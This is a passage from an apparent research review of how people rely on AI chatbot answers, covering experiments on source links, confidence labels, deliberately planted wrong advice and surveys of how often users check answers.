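That can't be the only reason, because sources also improved people's opinion of Theta's wrong answers. People rated how well Theta justified these answers at 2.81 out of 7 when it gave no explanation and 3.90 when it gave sources. The share of wrong answers they wanted to ask a follow-up question about also fell from 65% to 47% with sources, yet they accepted fewer of the wrong answers.

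The average combines people who opened links with people who didn't. People clicked no links in 74% of the cases with sources, and 189 of the 308 people never clicked at all. When Theta was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked, 24% if they didn't, and 19.5% if the answer had no sources. More careful people may click more, so clicking may not explain the whole gap between 37% and 24%. The overall improvement with sources is better evidence of an effect, because the researchers decided at random which answers had them.

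That improvement was about 8 percentage points, from 19.5% to 27.5%. Just over half of it came from the quarter of cases in which people clicked. The rest came from people who didn't click, but their 5-point improvement could be due to chance.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* suggests that, because so few people clicked the links, the benefit may have come more from the credibility of the linked sources than from their content. This could explain why confidence rose, but not why people rejected more wrong answers, since a respectable-looking source beside a wrong answer should make it more convincing.

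Whether links do more good than harm therefore depends on how many people open them:

change in overreliance = (share who don't open × rise among them) − (share who open × fall among them)

The same links can reduce overreliance in one audience and slightly increase it in another, depending on how many people open them. Suppose that links make people who ignore them 3 percentage points more likely to accept a wrong answer, and people who open them 30 points less likely. If 25% of people open them, overreliance falls by about 5 points (0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 30). If only 5% do, it rises by about 1 point (0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 30).

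People click on sources more when someone is watching. Participants in Kim and colleagues' observed sessions clicked on sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the online experiment. The lower figure may be more realistic outside an experiment about answering correctly. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026), people using ChatGPT hovered over references about 22% of the time and clicked about 12% of the time, more than on any other system tested. Satisfaction stayed high even for systems with less accurate references.

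Even people who opened a good source still accepted 63% of the wrong answers. One reason may be that Kim and colleagues found the links by asking a search engine why the wrong answer was correct, so it may have returned pages that didn't plainly contradict it. The researchers also warn that junk or broken links would presumably not help and could even make a wrong answer more convincing, though they didn't test this.

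### When people are told that an answer has no source

Telling readers when an answer has no sources is another way to make sources useful. In *Trust Me on This*, Łajewska and Balog (2026) showed people pairs of answers to the same question, one of higher quality than the other, and asked which they trusted more. People then chose again after seeing the same pair with extra information, which was a list of supporting passages, links from individual statements to passages, or a note on how much of the topic the answer covered.

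People chose the better answer in 84 of 300 comparisons without this information and in 165 of 300 with it. In the rest, they either chose the worse answer or rated the two as equally trustworthy. In 69 comparisons, people switched from the worse answer to the better one. Links from individual statements produced the most switches (27), followed by lists of passages (23) and notes on coverage (19), but these differences are small.

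The increase from 28% to 55% is large, but it doesn't show that sources help people spot errors. When people were given information about sources, the worse answer was one the model had written from memory. It counted as worse because it lacked sources, not because anyone had found it to be false. It was also labelled as having no traceable origin or verifiable references, and people may have been responding to that warning as much as to the sources on the other answer.

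Every label was truthful and favored the better answer, so the study couldn't test for over-trust. The data came from only 21 people, six of whom supplied 60% of the comparisons.

In their comments on factual questions, some participants said they preferred an answer because it had citations and they couldn't verify the other answer's numbers. Participants often ignored citations on matters of opinion. One wrote, "Sources are not needed for subjective questions." That seems sensible for "What do you think is the best Marvel movie?", one of the questions in the study. Łajewska and Balog call these findings preliminary, and they didn't randomly vary whether a question was factual.

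The distinction doesn't explain why Li and Aral's results varied by topic either. Links had no significant effect on trust for contested questions such as gun control and taxes, as the distinction would predict. But they also had no significant effect for the factual question of how often adults need vaccines, and they raised trust for civilian oversight of the police, which is about as contested as gun control.

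People also trusted answers for reasons unrelated to sources. They often preferred the worse answer when it was clearer or gave more practical advice, and specific examples made answers seem more trustworthy whether or not they were accurate.

### Mismatched citations and "I'm not sure"

If few people open links unprompted, an expression of doubt might persuade more of them to do so. Sohn, Hong and Park tested this in *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, a pilot study for a workshop in November 2025. The researchers acknowledge that their results are preliminary because only six people took part.

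Six participants answered obscure trivia questions with the help of a chatbot that was right half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure". Each answer had a button that opened its source, which either supported the answer or was a working link to an unrelated page. Participants opened the source for 70% of the answers that expressed doubt and for 30% of the others. When they opened the source, they accepted 58% of the answers with a supporting source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

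The first result is plausible and worth testing in a larger study. It fits the 2024 experiment on hedging described earlier, in which people searched the internet more often after a hedged answer.

Sohn and colleagues also report that doubt reduced acceptance mainly when the source was unrelated, but the evidence for this is very weak. Doubt lowered acceptance from 60% to 50% with unrelated sources and from 63% to 57% with matching ones. Each condition had 60 decisions, so these drops amount to six and four fewer acceptances.

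The acceptance rates are also hard to reconcile. They imply that when people did not open the source, they accepted about 62% of answers with a matching source and nearly 100% of those with an unrelated one. People who hadn't opened a source presumably couldn't tell whether it matched, so the two rates should have been similar. Averaging percentages across six people may account for some of the difference, but the figures are weak evidence.

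Sohn and colleagues also do not report how often people's final decisions were right. An answer with an unrelated source can still be correct, and rejecting a correct answer is underreliance.

### When a citation is evidence and when it is decoration

A citation is evidence that an answer is right only if right answers are more likely to have it than wrong ones. Aral and colleagues found references on 92% of Google's AI answers to questions that weren't about Covid. When nearly every answer has links, a reader who doesn't look any further can learn little from them about whether an answer is right.

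Whether the source *supports* the answer is much more informative. In the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, three physicians judged the citations for each of 192 questions. The AI was right on 93% of the questions where most of them thought at least one citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the rest. From these figures, it is possible to work out how often right and wrong answers seemed to have support:

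| | Right answers (168) | Wrong answers (24) |
|---|---|---|
| At least one citation seemed to support the answer | 143 (85%) | 11 (46%) |
| No citation seemed to support it | 25 (15%) | 13 (54%) |

The odds that an answer was right were 7 to 1 before anyone looked at the citations. They rose to 13 to 1 when a citation seemed to support the answer and fell to about 2 to 1 when none did. Missing support is therefore stronger evidence that an answer is wrong than apparent support is that it's right. But nearly half of the wrong answers seemed to have support, even to physicians, so finding a supportive passage isn't enough when the stakes are high. These figures are rough because there were only 24 wrong answers.

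People will check sources more often if it takes less effort, but making links more prominent isn't enough. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) tested four ways of displaying sources on 394 people. People hovered much more with the more visible displays, but they seldom clicked with any of the four.

Showing readers the evidence itself works better. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), citations on claims about a dataset opened a small window with the steps and results of the analysis. Compared with no explanation, the citations made correct claims seem more accurate and incorrect ones less accurate. Showing people the code behind an incorrect claim was less effective at exposing the error than the citations were, presumably because code is harder to read.

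Short passages from a source can also replace the whole document. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes a study in which people looked for known errors in AI-generated answers. Those who saw passages selected by a search tool worked faster than those with the full document, and about as accurately. A third aid was an AI-written explanation of whether the source supported the answer. It let people work quickly without reading the source, but the explanation also needed checking, and people relied on it too much and became less accurate, especially with long answers.

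## Experiments in which the AI gives wrong advice

Designers add confidence labels and source links partly to protect people from wrong answers. How much protection people need depends on how often they follow a wrong answer that nothing marks as doubtful. Researchers can measure this by deliberately showing people wrong AI advice, as in the trials with physicians described earlier, and recording whether they follow it. Some then test a remedy, such as telling people afterwards which answer was right.

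### When people stop saying "I don't know"

Many experiments on overreliance make people choose an answer, but outside the laboratory people can say they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether AI advice changes how often people say this (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*). Everyone answered six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could leave an answer blank or write "I don't know". Half the groups could consult a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. From the second experiment on, the researchers showed people the model's recorded wrong answers instead of querying it live.

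| Experiment | "I don't know" without AI | "I don't know" with AI | Right without AI | Right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, live AI | 36% | 6% | | |
| Second, recorded AI answers | 44% | 3% | | |
| Third, no money at stake | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third, money at stake | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth, no money at stake | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth, money at stake | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
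| Fifth, AI answer always shown, no money at stake | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Fifth, AI answer always shown, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

In the fourth experiment, with no money at stake, people without AI declined to answer 32% of the questions, got 28% right and got 40% wrong. With AI, they got 87% wrong. Of that 47-point increase, 30 points came from questions they would otherwise have declined to answer and 17 from questions they would have answered correctly. An overreliance rate counts both kinds of error the same, although only the second kind replaces a right answer.

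People were also much more confident in their answers when they had AI. In the third experiment, they rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. With no money at stake, their confidence averaged 29.6 without AI, when they got 28% right, and 75.9 with AI, when they got only 10% right. Their overconfidence therefore grew from about 2 points to about 66.

When money was at stake, people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know", so answering was worthwhile on average only if they were more than 50% sure. People with access to AI consulted it less often when money was at stake (4.5 times instead of 5.3 in the fourth experiment) and got more answers right. But they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. Based on the figures in the table, the average person in the fourth experiment lost about 36 cents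 with AI and 3 cents without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in "I don't know" answers "cannot be read as sensible delegation to a reliable tool", because the advice was usually wrong. This doesn't quite follow, because the participants couldn't know that it was wrong. Someone whose chatbot is usually right could sensibly accept its answer about the color of a football shirt. The experiments show that people seldom remain unsure once an answer is available, even when they didn't ask for it. As the researchers acknowledge, this hasn't been tested with an AI that is usually right.

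### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments to test whether people become more careful once they have seen an AI fail. Participants first answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers. Participants were warned in the instructions that the adviser might not always be correct.

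In the first three experiments the adviser was OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers told it which answer to argue for and allowed it to make things up. For the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time in some groups and for the wrong answer every time in others. Some people learned the correct answer after each conversation and others got no feedback. On the fifth question the adviser always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how many people switched to its answer:

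| Fifth question | Feedback, adviser right so far | Feedback, adviser wrong so far | No feedback, adviser right so far | No feedback, adviser wrong so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One the person was unsure of; adviser right about half the time (first two experiments) | 95% | 61% | 90% | 89% |
| One the person was sure of and right about; adviser always wrong (third experiment) | 67% | 21% | 38% | 48% |
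| The same, but with a one-line hint instead of a conversation | 25% | 6% | 19% | 16% |

When people received feedback, they learned to discount an adviser that kept getting things wrong, but without feedback its record made no significant difference. An adviser that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 48% of people to abandon a right answer, even though their initial confidence averaged 95%.

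On the fifth question the helpful adviser was wrong too, so all the figures in the second row are overreliance rates. These include the 67%, which can be mistaken for a sign of good judgment because the abstract presents it as how often people trusted a helpful model. Feedback lowered overreliance from 48% to 21% when the adviser had a bad record, but raised it from 38% to 67% when it had a good one. With about 50 people in each group, neither change is likely to be due to chance.

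Feedback therefore protects people from a bad adviser but makes them more likely to follow a good adviser's occasional mistakes. Current chatbots are right on most ordinary questions, so feedback about them would mostly increase trust. That may well be worthwhile, since someone who follows an adviser with an excellent record will usually be right. But they can't use feedback on past answers to identify which future answers will be wrong.

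Distrust can also make people reject good advice. In the first experiment, which included a third group whose adviser had been right half the time, people accepted 82% of the adviser's wrong answers to the fifth question and rejected 24% of its right ones. They rejected wrong answers no more often than right ones, so those who had learned to distrust the adviser presumably rejected good advice as well as bad.

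People without feedback resisted some falsehoods. During the first four conversations of the third experiment, 81% of the people who disagreed with the adviser came to agree with it when it was right, and 48% did when it was wrong. But they didn't carry this scepticism over to the next question. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable.

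That resistance also depended on how confident people were in their own answers. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that an AI adviser arguing for the truth had an advantage of about 17 percentage points with people who were 90% confident, but only about one point with people who were 50% confident. This is a problem for ordinary use, because people mostly consult chatbots about things they are unsure of.

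In the first experiment, too, people's reliance on the adviser did not match their stated trust in it. Those whose adviser had always been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% of them had just followed it.

In the fourth experiment, some people had a human adviser and others had GPT-5. Across all the conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. This difference may have had little to do with trust in AI, although the abstract says people trusted AI advisers more than human ones. Nobody told participants what kind of adviser they had, and about half of those with a human adviser thought it was an AI. The AI's messages were also about four times as long as the human advisers', and the humans often had to argue for answers they didn't believe.

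### When a good assistant turns bad

A chatbot with a good record can also start failing without warning, for example after an update. In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026), 917 people each answered three rounds of three questions about videos on the Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. Some had only the videos, while others could also ask an AI assistant that had processed them. In the last round, the researchers secretly switched one group to a version of the assistant that gave plausible but wrong answers.

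People could have checked any answer by watching a video, which lasted less than a minute in half of the study and a few minutes in the other half, but many didn't. In the last round, people with the deceptive assistant answered 45% of the questions on short videos and 60% of those on long videos without watching the part that contained the answer. They got about 20% of these questions right. When they did watch the relevant part, their accuracy was only 5 to 9 percentage points lower than that of people without AI.

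Careful people may be more likely to watch the video, so this comparison doesn't show exactly how much watching helped. Comparing whole groups is safer because the researchers assigned people to them at random. The published figures imply that people got about 43% of the long-video questions right with the deceptive assistant, compared with roughly three-quarters without any AI.

Average confidence stayed at about 4.5 out of 5 in every group, but people showed some signs of suspicion. On short videos, they checked the AI's answer against the video 15.7% of the time with the deceptive assistant, compared with 7.9% with the good one. On long videos the difference was smaller, at 13.8% compared with 9.9%.

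Participants used the deceptive assistant after two rounds with a good one. Among people who didn't watch the relevant part, those with the good assistant were 27 to 35 points more accurate than those without AI, so relying on it had been a sensible way to save time. Møller and colleagues note that their result reflects this earlier good experience as well as the effect of encountering a deceptive assistant.

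### Arguments for and against the answer

The text that comes with an answer might help people work out whether the answer is wrong when nobody tells them. In the study by Palod and colleagues, five groups of people judged answers to engineering entrance exam questions. One group saw only the answer, and a second also saw an explanation supporting it. A third saw the model's reasoning trace, the long working text that some models generate before they answer, and a fourth saw a summary of that trace. The fifth saw a two-sided explanation, with reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

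Palod and colleagues emphasise false trust, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, but their other results also give the overreliance rate. Half of the AI's answers were right, so accuracy is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. Rearranging gives:

wrong answers accepted = 1 + right answers accepted − 2 × accuracy

For the reasoning trace, that is 1 + 0.760 − 2 × 0.604 = 0.552, or about 55%. The paper also reports these rates directly, and the two versions differ by about a point at most:

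| What people saw | False trust | Overreliance, calculated | Overreliance, reported | Underreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 47.3% | 53% | 54.2% | 39.6% |
| Supporting explanation | 43.9% | 58% | 58.0% | 26.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 43.6% | 52% | 51.0% | 34.0% |
| Full reasoning trace | 41.9% | 55% | 54.0% | 25.0% |
| Reasons for and against | 40.9% | 47% | 46.9% | 32.3% |

The two measures rank the presentations differently. False trust was highest when people saw the answer alone, and every kind of explanation reduced it. The supporting explanation led to the most overreliance, while the full trace was about level with the answer alone. People who saw the trace accepted about as many wrong answers as those who saw only the answer, but many more right ones, which lowered their false trust.

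The two-sided explanation is a promising idea, but the evidence for it is thin. It did best on both measures. Palod and colleagues write that it was the only presentation with which people both accepted more right answers and rejected more wrong ones than with the answer alone, but in their table the summary also did both, as did the full trace by a very small margin. They also report no significance tests. Each group judged about 100 wrong answers, so the 7-point drop in overreliance with the two-sided explanation has a margin of error of about 14 points.

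Its advantage over the full trace also came at a cost. Both groups judged 60.4% of the answers correctly, but people with the two-sided explanation accepted about 7 points fewer wrong answers and rejected about 7 points more right ones. These effects cancel out when half the answers are wrong. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people reacted in the same way, they would judge 72% of answers correctly with the trace and 66% with the two-sided explanation:

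trace: 0.9 × 0.750 + 0.1 × 0.460 = 0.72

two-sided: 0.9 × 0.677 + 0.1 × 0.531 = 0.66

At that level of accuracy, the two-sided explanation would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were more than nine times as bad as rejecting a right one.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. In 83% of cases, they said the supporting explanation helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, even though the model had produced the answer separately from that explanation. The figure for the trace was 56.5%. When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers but judged only 56% of them correctly.

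### Explanations that people can check

One-sided explanations sometimes help people catch errors too. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave 80 people logic questions from the LSAT law school exam, with answers from ChatGPT-5. They chose the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them. They counted an error as corrected only if the person rejected the AI's wrong answer and found the right one, which is harder than just rejecting it.

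| What people saw | Right AI answers rejected | Wrong AI answers corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 37.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| AI-written explanation | 10.8% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Explanation by a human expert | 31.7% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Probability for each option | 45.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The AI-written explanation both reduced underreliance and helped people correct errors. People who saw it were more accurate than the AI itself, which is unusual in this research. People who saw probabilities corrected somewhat more errors than those who saw only the answer, but they also rejected more right answers, and their overall accuracy was about the same.

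Each group had only 20 people. The paper also reports the same test statistic for error correction as for overall accuracy, which looks like a copying mistake, so the accuracy result is safer to rely on.

On visual puzzles, by contrast, people shown AI-written explanations corrected only 16% of the AI's errors, the lowest share of any group, while those shown probabilities corrected 38%. These differences fell just short of statistical significance. The explanations and probabilities also came from different AI models, and one model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

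The results probably differ because readers can check an argument about a short written passage against the passage itself, but can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern or a physics derivation that is beyond them. If so, explanations help people catch wrong advice when they could have checked the answer themselves with some effort, and otherwise mostly persuade them to accept it.

### Making people think first, or check afterwards

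An older remedy is to slow people down by making them think for themselves, for example by having them decide before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, reported that these "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce overreliance.

Later experiments suggest that deciding on an answer before seeing the AI's advice is, on its own, weak protection against wrong advice. Everyone in the study by Jones and colleagues had already given an answer, and many still abandoned a correct one. The study had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much worse people would have done without answering beforehand.

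Deciding first may also make people cling to their own mistakes. In another experiment by Cohen and colleagues, 27 people solved visual puzzles alone and then saw the AI's answers. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50%. The researchers had told them that the AI was usually right about 76% of the time, so if it performed as usual, people would have done much better by always following it. The odds that someone switched to the AI's answer fell by about 42% with each extra point of confidence in their first answer, on a five-point scale.

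In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar had 477 people try what the participants believed was a new AI health assistant. It gave them false information, including the claim that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer. The researchers varied how conversational the assistant was and whether people could verify its answer. Some people saw a small icon warning of possible errors, some had a verification button they could click, some had to click the button to continue, and some had none of these.

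People found the false information more credible when the assistant was more conversational. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, a warning icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked a button to check the information. Some people had to click it, and nearly half of those who had a choice did so. People who clicked voluntarily may already have had doubts, so requiring the click is the fairer test of whether checking itself lowers trust.

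Because the assistant was always wrong, the experiment couldn't measure underreliance, where people reject right answers. Even a button that made people doubt every answer would have looked like a success. A required check also takes time on every right answer, and in ordinary use most answers are right. Highlighting the doubtful part of an answer, the remedy described earlier, at least directs people to the part they need to check.

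Yazan (2026) found that people relied too much on a chatbot even when they could search the web. Whether they checked an answer depended mainly on how much they already trusted chatbots, not on the answer itself. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. People who consulted additional AI sources were more accurate, but those who used ordinary web search were not. As in the health experiment, a friendly style did harm, here by making people more likely to agree with the chatbot when it was wrong.

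### From planted errors to harm in ordinary use

These experiments estimate how often people accept an answer when it is wrong. How often people end up accepting wrong answers also depends on how often the AI is wrong:

wrong answers accepted per 100 = 100 × share of answers that are wrong × overreliance rate

Experimenters set the share of AI answers that are wrong. If half the answers are wrong and people accept 54% of those, they accept 27 wrong answers per 100 answers. If only 5% are wrong, they accept 2.7 per 100 at the same overreliance rate. Newer models would have made far fewer mistakes than Step 3.5 Flash on the film questions. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three failed on the hardest question but were often right on the others.

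The overreliance rate may change with the error rate, so substituting a real error rate into the formula isn't enough. The results on feedback suggest that people who repeatedly see an AI succeed are likely to accept more of its rare mistakes. If overreliance rose to 90% for a system that is wrong 5% of the time, people would accept 4.5 wrong answers per 100 instead of 2.7, which is two-thirds more but still far below 27.

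Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than real ones. The claim about ginger is easier to doubt than a slightly wrong dose. But the adviser in the study by Jones and colleagues had instructions to defend its false answers, whereas an ordinary chatbot might back down when a user objects. Even GPT-4.5 occasionally gave in despite its instructions, and then hardly ever persuaded anyone. The number of wrong answers people accept also doesn't measure harm, because believing a wrong answer about a film harms no one.

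The randomised study *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) came closer to ordinary use by leaving the AI's errors as they were. In it, 1,298 people in the UK read medical scenarios and said which conditions might be responsible and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while the comparison group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly web searches or their own knowledge.

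Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The comparison group chose the right action just as often and named a relevant condition significantly more often.

Accepting wrong advice explains only part of this result. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out important information, and nine of those people never supplied more. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, depending on the model, but people included one in their final answer at most about half as often. People were also poor at choosing among the models' suggestions. Only 34% of the conditions the models mentioned were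 relevant, compared with 39% of the conditions people listed in their final answers.

An experiment with planted errors would miss most of these problems, because everyone gets the same wrong answer whatever they type. In an extreme case, two people described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, but the AI told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. An experiment with planted errors would also miss the harm people suffer by ignoring good advice.

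This study doesn't provide a rate of harm either, because the participants were acting out scenarios rather than worrying about their own symptoms, and the models date from 2024. Newer models make fewer medical errors and may be better at asking for missing details, but Bean and colleagues found that neither exam scores nor conversations with simulated patients reliably predicted how well real people did with a model. Researchers will have to test newer chatbots with people to learn whether they have closed the gap.

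## Surveys and interviews on how people read the indicators and check answers

Surveys and interviews can reveal what people think a confidence label or citation link means, which experiments on whether people accept an answer seldom show. For example, making an "85% confident" label more accurate would not help someone who thinks it means the chatbot has already checked its work. Surveys and interviews are less reliable for measuring how often people check answers, because people forget and many feel they ought to check, so they may overstate how often they do.

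### What "85% confident" means to people

Before running their experiment, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI tools daily or weekly. In hour-long online sessions in March 2025, the interviewees looked at mock-ups of a chatbot answering questions about a drug's side effects and explained how they understood the different ways the mock-ups showed high or low confidence.

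All eight interviewees wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or the share that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked the answer: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that." Several people switched between meanings during the interview.

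These readings can lead to very different levels of trust. Suppose an answer makes ten claims, each with an 85% chance of being right, and the developer labels the answer "85%". If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten claims are right is about 20% (0.85¹⁰). A reader who takes the label as the chance that the whole answer is right will trust the answer far too much, even though the label is accurate in the sense the developer intended.

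The mock-ups may have prompted some of these interpretations. One included a pop-up explaining that the rating reflected source quality, and another used the phrase "reliable sources agree" to indicate high confidence.

Eight interviews can show that a misunderstanding exists but not how common it is, and they can also miss one. If 10% of users understood confidence in some other way, there would be a 43% chance (0.9⁸) that none of the eight did. All the interviewees were under 30, and many of the published quotations come from one 17-year-old. Warren and colleagues later surveyed 1,000 people but did not ask them what confidence meant, so it remains unclear how many users read "high confidence" as "already checked".

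That 17-year-old described a more sensible use of the indicator, deciding "how much research I should put in myself". But he also said that for a question about his health he would want the figure to be 100%, which no system could honestly offer. If a chatbot were confident and wrong, he said, he "would probably not use AI again". People may overestimate how strongly they would react, since high confidence made only a small difference to the loss of trust in the later experiment.

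The same interviewee also said a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research", although he had followed AI-provided links to websites that didn't exist. Another said she probably wouldn't check sources if she were in a rush. Interviewees liked designs that quoted the relevant passage from the source, because these made checking easier.

### How often people say they check

In May 2025, Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American adults from an online panel who used an AI chatbot at least once a month. They report that 94.7% checked answers some but not all of the time, 3.9% never checked and 1.4% always did.

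The figures behind the 94.7% also mean that 98.6% of users sometimes don't check. The 94.7% seems to come from a list of seven methods that people rated from "never" to "always". If so, it includes people whose only check is occasionally talking a topic over with a friend.

The most common ways of checking an answer were looking for more information online, reviewing the chatbot's sources and seeing what other people had said online. Asking the chatbot how confident it was and comparing several chatbots were the least common. Yet 79% of people said it was important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health, and 59% said so even for everyday questions. People may expect a chatbot to tell them when it is unsure, or not realise that they can ask. Asking would probably not help them much, because a chatbot's stated confidence can be very unreliable.

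About 45% of survey respondents were "quite" or "extremely" confident that they could judge the accuracy of AI answers, and another 35% were "moderately" confident. This confidence seems misplaced, because people whom Warren and colleagues recruited from the same panel a month later for an experiment rated right answers barely higher than wrong ones. In the survey, 81% said they had received inaccurate answers in the past 30 days, but they could report only the errors they had noticed.

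Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) surveyed 192 people online between December 2024 and January 2025 for *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*. Nearly all of them were in Germany, Switzerland or Austria. Among the 187 who used language models, 38% said they always checked the answers, 51% said they checked selectively and 11% said they never checked.

It is unlikely that 38% of these users always check when only 1.4% of the Americans do. Differences between the survey questions more likely explain the gap. To count as always checking in the American survey, a person may have had to answer "always" for all seven methods, including asking an expert. In the German-language survey, they only had to say that they always checked. Some participants also said they checked everything but admitted relying uncritically on AI-written summaries.

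Ryser and colleagues also cite 2025 research by the University of Melbourne and KPMG. It put the share of employees who rely on what AI produces without checking it at 66%, and more than half had made mistakes at work because they relied on AI too much. The widely quoted 66% conflicts with both surveys if it means that two-thirds of employees never check. If it includes everyone who sometimes doesn't check, it is close to the 62% in the German-language survey who checked selectively or never. The second reading is more plausible, but a manager who says "two-thirds of staff don't check" is making a much stronger claim.

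### How meeting false answers changes trust

Ryser and colleagues mainly studied how trust changes when people discover that a chatbot has made something up. About two-thirds of the users (68%) said this had happened to them, 18% said it hadn't and 14% weren't sure. Trust was unchanged for 49%, slightly lower for 20% and much lower for 31%.

The researchers conclude that people adjusted their trust to the situation instead of losing trust overall. Many of the comments fit that conclusion, but half of the users reported losing some trust. The 49% who reported no change may also include people who had never noticed a false answer. If everyone without a clear experience of a false answer reported no change, then only a quarter of those who had encountered one kept their trust intact (17 of the 68 percentage points).

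The survey itself lowered some people's trust by showing them an example of a false answer. "Damn, now I have even less trust," one participant wrote. The 31% therefore reflects the effect of this example as well as the effect of everyday errors.

About one in nine users said they deliberately adapted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", but put the figure at 70–80% when the answer had to be correct. The participant was probably describing reliance rather than trust, since an answer doesn't become less likely to be true when more depends on it. It is reasonable to demand more evidence before acting on an answer when the stakes are high.

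Nobody compared the participants' trust with the accuracy of the answers they had received, so we can't tell whether it was well adjusted. Several participants decided what to check by intuition. One said, "If the answers seem strange to me, I follow my gut instinct." Ryser and colleagues recommend intuition as an aid, especially when people can't check, but warn that it can mislead. The warning deserves more weight than the recommendation, because gut instinct catches errors that look odd but can miss plausible ones. The users of the car-buying tool described earlier all accepted its wrong cargo figures because nothing about them looked odd.

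One in five participants suggested that chatbots should consistently cite sources, several proposed a confidence score, and 16% wanted clear warnings that answers might be wrong. These requests show that people feel they lack a basis for judging answers, but they don't show that people would use one well.

### Whether trusting people check more or less

In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers less when they had checked the citations. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), a large survey covering Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the UK and the US, seems to show the opposite. Among people who had seen AI search answers in the past week, 46% of those who trusted such answers said they always or often clicked through to the sources, compared with only 20% of those who distrusted them.

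The survey asked about people's general trust in AI search answers and their usual habits, whereas the experiment recorded trust in particular answers. Both results can be true at once. In this invented example, an enthusiast and a sceptic each read 100 answers and rate their trust from 1 to 10:

| | Answers checked | Average trust when checked | Average trust when not checked |
|---|---|---|---|
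| Enthusiast | 20 | 7.5 | 8.5 |
| Sceptic | 5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |
| Both together | 25 | 7.1 | 7.4 |

The enthusiast trusts AI more and checks its answers four times as often, as in the survey. But both people give lower ratings to the answers they check than to those they don't, as in the experiment.

The Reuters Institute offers two explanations for its result. People may click to learn more about a subject, not to test the answer. Or people who click may find that the sources match the answers and come to trust AI more. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations because it measured trust and clicking at the same time.

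Faulty memory could also contribute. People who trust AI answers might overstate how often they click, because clicking makes their trust look better founded. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because Li and Aral logged clicks instead of asking about them and also found that more trusting people clicked more.

Self-reports are less useful for estimating how often people check. Across the six countries, 33% of people who had seen AI search answers said they always or often clicked through, 37% said sometimes and 28% said rarely or never. People can mean different things by "often", and even if most people check sometimes, they may check few of the answers they see. In the experiment by Ding and colleagues, 42% of people who saw citations checked at least one, but they did so on only about a tenth of the answers.

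Browsing records don't rely on people remembering what they clicked. Lieb (2025) reports in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that people who saw an AI summary in March 2025 clicked through to other websites less often than people who didn't see one. The Reuters Institute considers its survey broadly in line with web-tracking data, but such data can't show why someone clicked or whether they believed the summary.

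The percentage also depends on which respondents are counted. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reports that only 4% of respondents in a later Reuters Institute survey in 27 markets said they always or often clicked from chatbots to original sources. This can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's 33%, because the 4% is a share of all respondents, many of whom don't use chatbots for news. If only 12% of respondents used them for news, 4% would be a third of those users. The earlier survey also asked about search answers rather than chatbots.

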